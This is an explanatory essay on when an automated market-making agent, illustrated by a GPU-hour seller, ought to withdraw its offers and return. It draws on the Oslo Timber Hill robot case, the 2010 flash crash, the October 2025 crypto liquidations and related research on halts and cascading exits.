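The American broker Timber Hill ran a robot that posted bids and asks in thinly traded shares on the Oslo exchange. Between November 2007 and March 2008, two day traders who did not know each other noticed that the robot moved its prices after every trade, however small. The Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012) describes how they used this. A trader bought a fairly large block of shares from the robot, then made several small purchases. After each one, the robot raised both its bid and its ask. The trader then sold the block back to the robot at the higher bid, usually within a few minutes. The two traders made about 243,000 and 156,000 kroner before fees.

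A lower court convicted the traders of market manipulation, but an appeal court acquitted them, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal. The judge who wrote the decision found that the trades fit the wording of the ban but concluded, with some doubt, that the law should not punish the traders, who had acted openly and were too small to do the market much harm. The judge also thought that a firm might reasonably accept an exploitable program because a better one could cost more. Another judge, Tønder, disagreed, so an agent's operator cannot count on the law either to punish such tactics or to permit them.

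Timber Hill had never published the robot's rule, but according to Information Age, Svend Egil Larsen, one of the traders, said that a handful of trades against the robot were enough to reveal its pattern.

The mistake in Timber Hill's robot was that it responded as strongly to small trades as to large ones. If the GPU agent raised its price by 2 cents after every order, a rival could place eleven one-hour orders and lift the price from $2.10 to $2.32, just above the rival's own price. This would cost the rival $2.20 more than buying wholesale, which it would recover if the price stayed up for more than about seven minutes. An agent that bases its response on the number of hours sold does better, because a rival cannot get a large response from a tiny purchase.

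### How a rival would answer each defense

**Costly or public signals.** The safest triggers are those that a rival can set off only by spending money it won't get back, and those that it cannot influence, such as a scheduled price revision or an official storm warning. A rival can still exploit a schedule by raising its own price while the agent's offers are withdrawn, but it cannot cause extra withdrawals. However, these triggers fire late or miss most jumps.

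The agent can require several independent sources to agree before it withdraws. If it withdraws only when two of three wholesalers raise their prices, a rival has to move two of them. But the sources may not be independent. The bitcoin contracts settled on a price averaged across major exchanges, and pushing the price still worked, probably because other traders quickly carry a price change from one exchange to the next. Sources of different kinds, such as a price and a count of free machines, are harder to move together. Waiting for a second source also leaves the agent exposed to a real jump until that source confirms it.

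**Limits per counterparty.** The agent can cap how much any one customer contributes to an alarm, so that no single buyer can set it off, but a rival will then open more accounts. Shen and colleagues traced the spoiled trades on Polymarket to 47,441 addresses, 65% of which appeared in only one failed settlement, and one funder set up 24,539 new wallets in five days. The cap works only where new accounts are hard to open, for example because the agent verifies the company behind each one. The agent could also reserve part of its sales limit for customers who have bought before, which stops a rival with new accounts from buying it all but gives genuine new customers worse service.

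On a weak alarm, the agent can cut its limit from 5 hours to 2 instead of withdrawing. It then turns away about one customer in 30, so ten minutes at the lower limit are worth only about 10 cents to the rival. Alternatively, the agent could keep the 5-hour limit and raise its price to $2.25. The rival gains nothing from this, because a customer who refuses to pay $2.25 will not pay the rival's $2.30. Both responses leave the agent partly exposed. A jump to $2.40 would cost it 60 cents with the lower limit or 75 cents with the higher price, while a full withdrawal would cost it nothing.

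Short suspensions can make forcing a withdrawal unprofitable. If each suspension lasts one minute, a rival that wants the agent gone for ten minutes has to fake the trigger ten times. If each fake costs 50 cents, the rival spends $5 to gain $3. Short suspensions don't help when the trigger costs nothing to fake, since the rival can keep repeating it. They also return the agent sooner to a market that may still be dangerous.

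**Partly random thresholds.** With a fixed alarm at 5 hours, a sniper can buy 4 hours at a time without setting it off. If the agent draws the threshold at random from 3, 4 and 5 hours, the sniper can safely buy only 2. But a rival that wants to set off the alarm can still keep buying until the offer disappears. This would cost it 40 cents on average, compared with 50 cents under the fixed threshold. Ignoring a random half of alarms would double the rival's cost, but the agent would also ignore half of the real alarms. Random draws also make the agent's conduct harder to audit, unless it logs each draw.

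The best combination for the GPU agent is probably to collect payment first, cut the limit when sales look suspicious, and withdraw fully only when the wholesale price itself moves or the readings stop.

### Whether to keep the rule secret

Keeping the agent's rule secret makes the first attack harder, because a rival has to find out what the agent responds to. The Oslo traders did so in only a few trades. An agent that deals with the public all day cannot hide its responses, and an attacker with many accounts can test them without attracting attention.

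Regulators have a better case for vagueness than the GPU agent does. Brogaard and colleagues suggest that authorities deliberately leave the definition of spoofing ambiguous to discourage it. This can work because a trader who guesses wrong may face a fine like the $920 million JPMorgan paid in 2020. A rival that guesses wrong about the agent's trigger loses perhaps 50 cents and learns something about the trigger.

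Publishing the rule lets customers tell a genuine suspension from a pretext, and lets outsiders point out a cheap way to fake the trigger before a rival uses it. IEX could publish its formula because anyone trying to cause a false alarm would have to move quotes on other exchanges, where somebody might trade against them. The GPU agent cannot safely publish a rule based on free machines, but keeping that rule secret would protect the agent only until a rival worked it out.

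The agent should therefore choose a rule that would meet the cost-of-faking condition even if the rival knew every detail. It can then publish which kinds of events make it withdraw and how long it stays away, and keep the exact thresholds private as a small extra obstacle. Before launch, the designer should give the complete rule to someone playing the rival and ask them to find the cheapest way to keep the agent out of the market for an hour.

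## Deciding when to return, and what happens when many agents leave at once

The agent earns nothing until it returns, whether it withdrew for a good reason or because a rival tricked it. It loses customers while it waits, but returning too early exposes it to the danger it left to avoid. The designer should write the return rule together with the withdrawal rule, so that nobody has to improvise one during a crisis.

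### Coming back in stages

The GPU agent should have fresh data again before it posts a new offer. It could wait for five readings in a row to arrive on time, which takes about two minutes, because a failing feed may deliver one recent reading and then stall. Its wholesale sources should also agree to within a few cents.

The agent should also be able to explain any losses. If it withdrew for the noon price revision, a program can confirm that the revision has happened. If it stopped because it kept reaching its sales limit, a person should find the cause before it returns, since a misplaced decimal point would not show up in the wholesale data.

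The agent can then return with a small quantity and a wide margin. The table assumes that the wholesale price is back at $2.00.

| Stage | Price | Most hours sold between readings | Loss if the wholesale price jumps to $2.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two minutes | $2.20 | 1 | $0.20 |
| Next two minutes | $2.15 | 2 | $0.50 |
| After that | $2.10 | 5 | $1.50 |

The first stage costs little. If half the customers refuse to pay $2.20, the other half pay twice the usual margin, so the agent earns about 9 cents a minute instead of 10. The agent should withdraw its offers again if it makes a losing sale or misses a reading in any stage. When it returns, it should calculate new offers from the latest reading and never restore the ones it saved when it left.

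### Why returning should be harder than leaving

In the earlier CUSUM example, the agent adds 1 to a score when the wholesaler's free machines fall, subtracts 1 otherwise, and withdraws at 5. If it returned when the score dropped to 4, one reading without a fall would bring it back, and the next fall in free machines would make it withdraw again. The table compares return thresholds, assuming that the agent keeps updating the score while its offers are withdrawn.

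| Return when the score falls to | Average wait after a false alarm | Chance of another false alarm before the score reaches 0 | Chance of returning during a real shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 seconds | 33% | Up to 33% |
| 3 | 40 seconds | 11% | Up to 11% |
| 2 | 60 seconds | 3% | Up to 4% |
| 0 | 100 seconds | None | Up to 0.4% |

Waiting for 2 instead of 4 costs about 7 cents in ordinary sales and removes most of the flicker. Engineers call this gap between two thresholds hysteresis. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

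An agent benefits from a gap between its thresholds for withdrawing and returning because the signal is noisy and switching has drawbacks. Customers' programs may drop a seller whose price keeps vanishing, and a market maker on an exchange loses its place in the queue when it withdraws. The gap should be narrower if customers who find no offer seldom come back.

### Testing a rule on past data

The designer can replay recorded prices and orders through the rule and add up the losses it would have avoided, the good trades it would have missed, and the share of time the agent would have been present. For the CUSUM rule with a threshold of 5, a five-minute absence and no sales limit, the earlier figures imply about $58 of avoided losses a day, 105 missed sales and a presence of 93%. The missed sales cost $10.50 if those customers come back, but about $115 if one in ten never does, which is more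 than the losses avoided. The designer also needs to measure presence separately for volatile hours, since an agent could be present 93% of the time overall and still be away whenever customers need it most.

Replaying past records can easily make a rule look better than it is. The replay must give the program each price at the time it reached the agent, not at the source's timestamp, and each withdrawal must take as long as it does in practice. The records don't include orders that never came because the agent was absent, so the API should log every request that arrives when there is no offer.

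The designer should also test the rule on different events from those used to tune it. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) examined seven crashes in bitcoin futures between 2022 and 2025. It developed its analysis on the October 2025 crash, tested it on the August 2024 crash, and then extended it to all seven. The warning signs differed from crash to crash, so a trigger that would have caught the last crash may miss the next. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) used the October 2025 crash as a stress test for a trading model, which is a good idea, but a single crash is weak evidence of how the model would perform in others.

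A deeper limitation of replay is that the recorded prices don't respond to the agent's actions. Real prices would barely respond to an agent that sells one GPU-hour a minute, but they would respond to a maker that supplies a tenth of the market, or to a small maker and its competitors if they use the same rule.

### How one exit leads to others

If a maker supplies a share $w$ of the offers in a market and leaves, the cost of trading a given quantity rises by a factor of about

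$$\frac{1}{1-w}.$$

*Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (Sepper, 2026) derives that each market maker's exit raises the cost of trading by more than the last, assuming that this cost is inversely proportional to depth, the total quantity on offer near the current price. With ten equal makers, the first exit raises the cost by 11%, but five exits double it and eight multiply it by five.

The makers who stay also have to buy more. Suppose sellers want to unload $10 million, and no maker can safely buy more than $2 million. Ten makers would buy $1 million each. If six leave, the remaining four would have to buy $2.5 million each, so they leave too. Each exit is prudent, even if the first six left over a false alarm.

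### May 6, 2010

American share prices plunged within minutes on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, from the futures regulator, the CFTC, collects the findings that its staff and the SEC's published that September. A fund company's program had begun selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. Standing bids for those contracts shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

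According to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), the chairman of the futures exchange CME, prices then dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of just 1,100 contracts, and an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. The contract reopened at 1,056.75 and rose more than 40 points in three minutes.

Individual shares fared worse. Many market makers' programs had paused automatically because prices had moved beyond preset limits. Staff then had to judge whether the data were wrong, how much more risk the firm could bear, and whether exchanges would later cancel the trades. Some firms widened their spreads or offered fewer shares, but many withdrew completely. More than 20,000 trades occurred at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny. Those trades hit stub quotes, placeholder prices that market makers had posted with no intention of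 trading.

The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011), which reviewed the crash, noted that delays in the consolidated price feed led many electronic traders to withdraw, even though the delays did not affect trade prices. A check for stale prices that is sensible for one firm thus helped to empty the market when many firms used one. Many strategies also stayed off until senior staff reviewed and manually reset them.

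CME's pause stopped buyers and sellers together, whereas the makers' private pauses removed buyers while the selling continued. That probably explains much of the difference, though the committee doubted that five seconds would be enough if real news caused a fall.

### October 10, 2025

On October 10, 2025, the United States announced 100% tariffs on Chinese imports, and exchanges liquidated about $19 billion of cryptocurrency traders' leveraged positions, a record. A leveraged position is a bet made largely with borrowed money, and an exchange liquidates it (closes it by force) when the trader's deposit is nearly gone.

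*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2026) shows why this depends on makers. Suppose a trader deposits $1,000 and buys $10,000 worth of a coin. If the price falls 9%, the exchange sells the position and $100 of the deposit is left. If there are too few bids and the position sells at 12% down, the loss is $1,200, and somebody else has to cover the missing $200. The sale also pushes the price lower, which forces more liquidations. When an exchange's reserves run out, it closes other traders' profitable positions. Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes.

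Several firms measured how far depth fell, including Wintermute, a large market maker, in its *Market Update* (2025). Amberdata's *The Liquidity That Vanished* counts only offers within 0.1% of the current price, while CfC St. Moritz's *Did the October 10 Crash Permanently Reshape Crypto Liquidity?* looks at bitcoin offers within 1%. Sepper also estimated the number of makers by calculating how many equal-sized ones would produce the observed concentration.

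| Measure | Before | Lowest | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth within 1% on Hyperliquid (Sepper) | $1,124 million | $284 million | Not given |
| Makers per token on Hyperliquid (Sepper) | 8.7 | 2.8 | 6.9 three hours later |
| Depth on centralized exchanges (Wintermute) | 100% | About 35% | Over 90% within 35 minutes |
| Depth within 0.1% (Amberdata) | $48 million | $26 million | $29 million three months later |
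| Bitcoin depth within 1% (CfC St. Moritz) | About $8 million | About $3 million | About $6 million |

The firms disagree partly because they looked at different distances from the middle price. Kaiko's *When October Surprise Meets Crypto Liquidity Drought* (2025) found that several exchanges had almost no offers near the middle price for some minutes, while bids 4% to 10% away remained. Wintermute says that makers came back at wider prices. It has an interest in saying so, since critics accused makers of deserting the market, but Kaiko's data are consistent with its account.

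The order of events is less clear. Sepper's figures show that depth on Hyperliquid had already fallen by a third on the morning of October 10, twelve hours before the main collapse. The lowest depth figure is from 20:00 UTC, about when Sepper's cascade begins, so we cannot tell from it how many makers left before prices fell and how many left because prices fell.

The recovery was uneven. 中财网's *10/10闪崩一年后 比特币和以太币流动性已重建* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives bitcoin depth within 1% as $11.7 million on October 7, 2026, about 75% more than on the day of the crash. For smaller coins, depth within 5% was about a third lower than at the start of 2025. Makers may have moved to the big coins for reasons unrelated to the crash, but the smaller markets have stayed thin for a year. Bitcoin's recovery was also insecure, with depth nearly 38% below the year's high by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes'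 *Bitcoin Market Depth Falls Nearly 38%* (2026).

### Halting the whole market

A halt gives makers time to check their data without anyone having to be the only buyer. The first version after the 2010 crash paused a share for at least five minutes if its price had moved by 10% within five minutes. The committee pointed out that a single erroneous trade could set off the pause, and that trading stayed closed even if buyers had already returned. It recommended adding price bands, which block trades outside a set range but let trading resume as soon as someone offers a price inside it, with a pause only if nobody does. The same reasoning favors having an agent return when certain conditions are met rather than when a timer runs out.

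Halts can also cause the rush they are meant to prevent, because traders who fear being locked in sell before the halt arrives. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide halt that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On January 7, the market hit the 7% limit about two minutes after trading resumed from the first pause, and regulators suspended the rule the next day.

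The wider evidence is mixed. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) found that bids vanished and sell orders soared as shares approached their daily limit on crash days, and interpreted this as a magnet effect. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found instead that trading calmed down before shares hit their limits. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviewed earlier studies and found no consensus. These studies concern limits on single shares, and panic near such a limit on a crash day could be due to whatever caused the crash rather than to the limit. The magnet effect may well be stronger when a whole market halts, because sellers cannot switch to another share. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found in a simulation that halts worked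 as well as price limits against erroneous orders in one share, but warned that an approaching index-wide halt can speed up the fall.

Short halts with a wide gap between the first and second limit therefore seem worth having on stock exchanges. They would help less in cryptocurrency markets, because nobody can halt every exchange at once, and sellers would move to the exchanges still open.

### Different thresholds for different makers

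*Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback* (2026) models stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price has fallen by a set amount. Suppose every $1 million of sales lowers the price by 0.1 percentage points. If traders have placed $5 million of stop-loss orders for each point of decline, a one-point fall triggers sales that lower the price another half point, then a quarter, and so on, for a total fall of two points. If they have placed $12 million, each point of decline causes another 1.2 points, and the price keeps falling until the orders run out. The total amount of stop-loss orders matters less than how many are set at nearly the same price.

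Withdrawal thresholds probably behave similarly, since each exit makes the next sale move the price further. Makers could spread out their exits by choosing different thresholds or by cutting size in steps. But each maker still has an incentive to leave just before the others, and agents built from the same template may all keep its default threshold. A venue could help by assigning thresholds, at least for the protections it runs itself.

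### Duties to stay and pay for staying

The case for a duty to quote is that staying is much safer when everyone stays. Ten makers who are required to stay can share $10 million of selling that would ruin any one of them, and they profit if the panic passes. Wintermute found that the 50 largest tokens rebounded by 84% on average within half an hour of their lows. But a maker cannot know during a fall whether the price will recover, and if the fall follows real bad news, it would have to keep buying as the price dropped.

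A duty to stay open is also costly in calm markets. Suppose a marketplace requires the GPU agent to stay open all day without a sales limit, and the wholesale price jumps 30 times in one hour. Those jumps cost the agent $180, and it loses $36 over the day. A seller free to leave for that hour earns $138. To earn as much, the bound agent would have to charge about $2.19 all day, and customers would go to sellers without the duty.

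The advisory committee was wary of relying on duties for similar reasons. Even the strong duties that exchanges once imposed did little in extreme volatility because the risks were too great, and competition has since removed the profits that paid for them. A weak duty may achieve nothing. In 2010 three large trading firms proposed that makers quote at the best price at least 5% of the time, according to InvestmentNews' *Are high-tech market makers making a mess of the markets?*. That is about 20 minutes of a trading day, so a maker could meet the duty in the morning and not quote at the best price again that day. A duty to quote at any price produces stub quotes. The legal duties described earlier avoid some of these problems by excusing makers in exceptional circumstances, so they lapse in the worst crashes.

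Forcing a maker to quote when its data have failed is even worse, because it would post prices it has reason to think are wrong. A maker that goes bankrupt also cannot return when the panic ends.

Paying makers to stay has fewer drawbacks. The committee suggested peak-load pricing, in which an exchange raises both the fee it charges takers and the rebate it pays makers when markets turn volatile, much as power companies charge more at busy hours. People who need to trade in a crisis then pay the makers who serve them. With a limit of 5 hours between readings and six jumps an hour, the GPU agent loses $3 an hour by staying, so a payment slightly above that would keep it in the market. The committee expected some makers to leave in a sudden crash whatever the pay, and another objection is that higher fees will push trades off the exchange. Payments would work best early in a decline, while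 enough makers remain that none has to take on more than it can bear.
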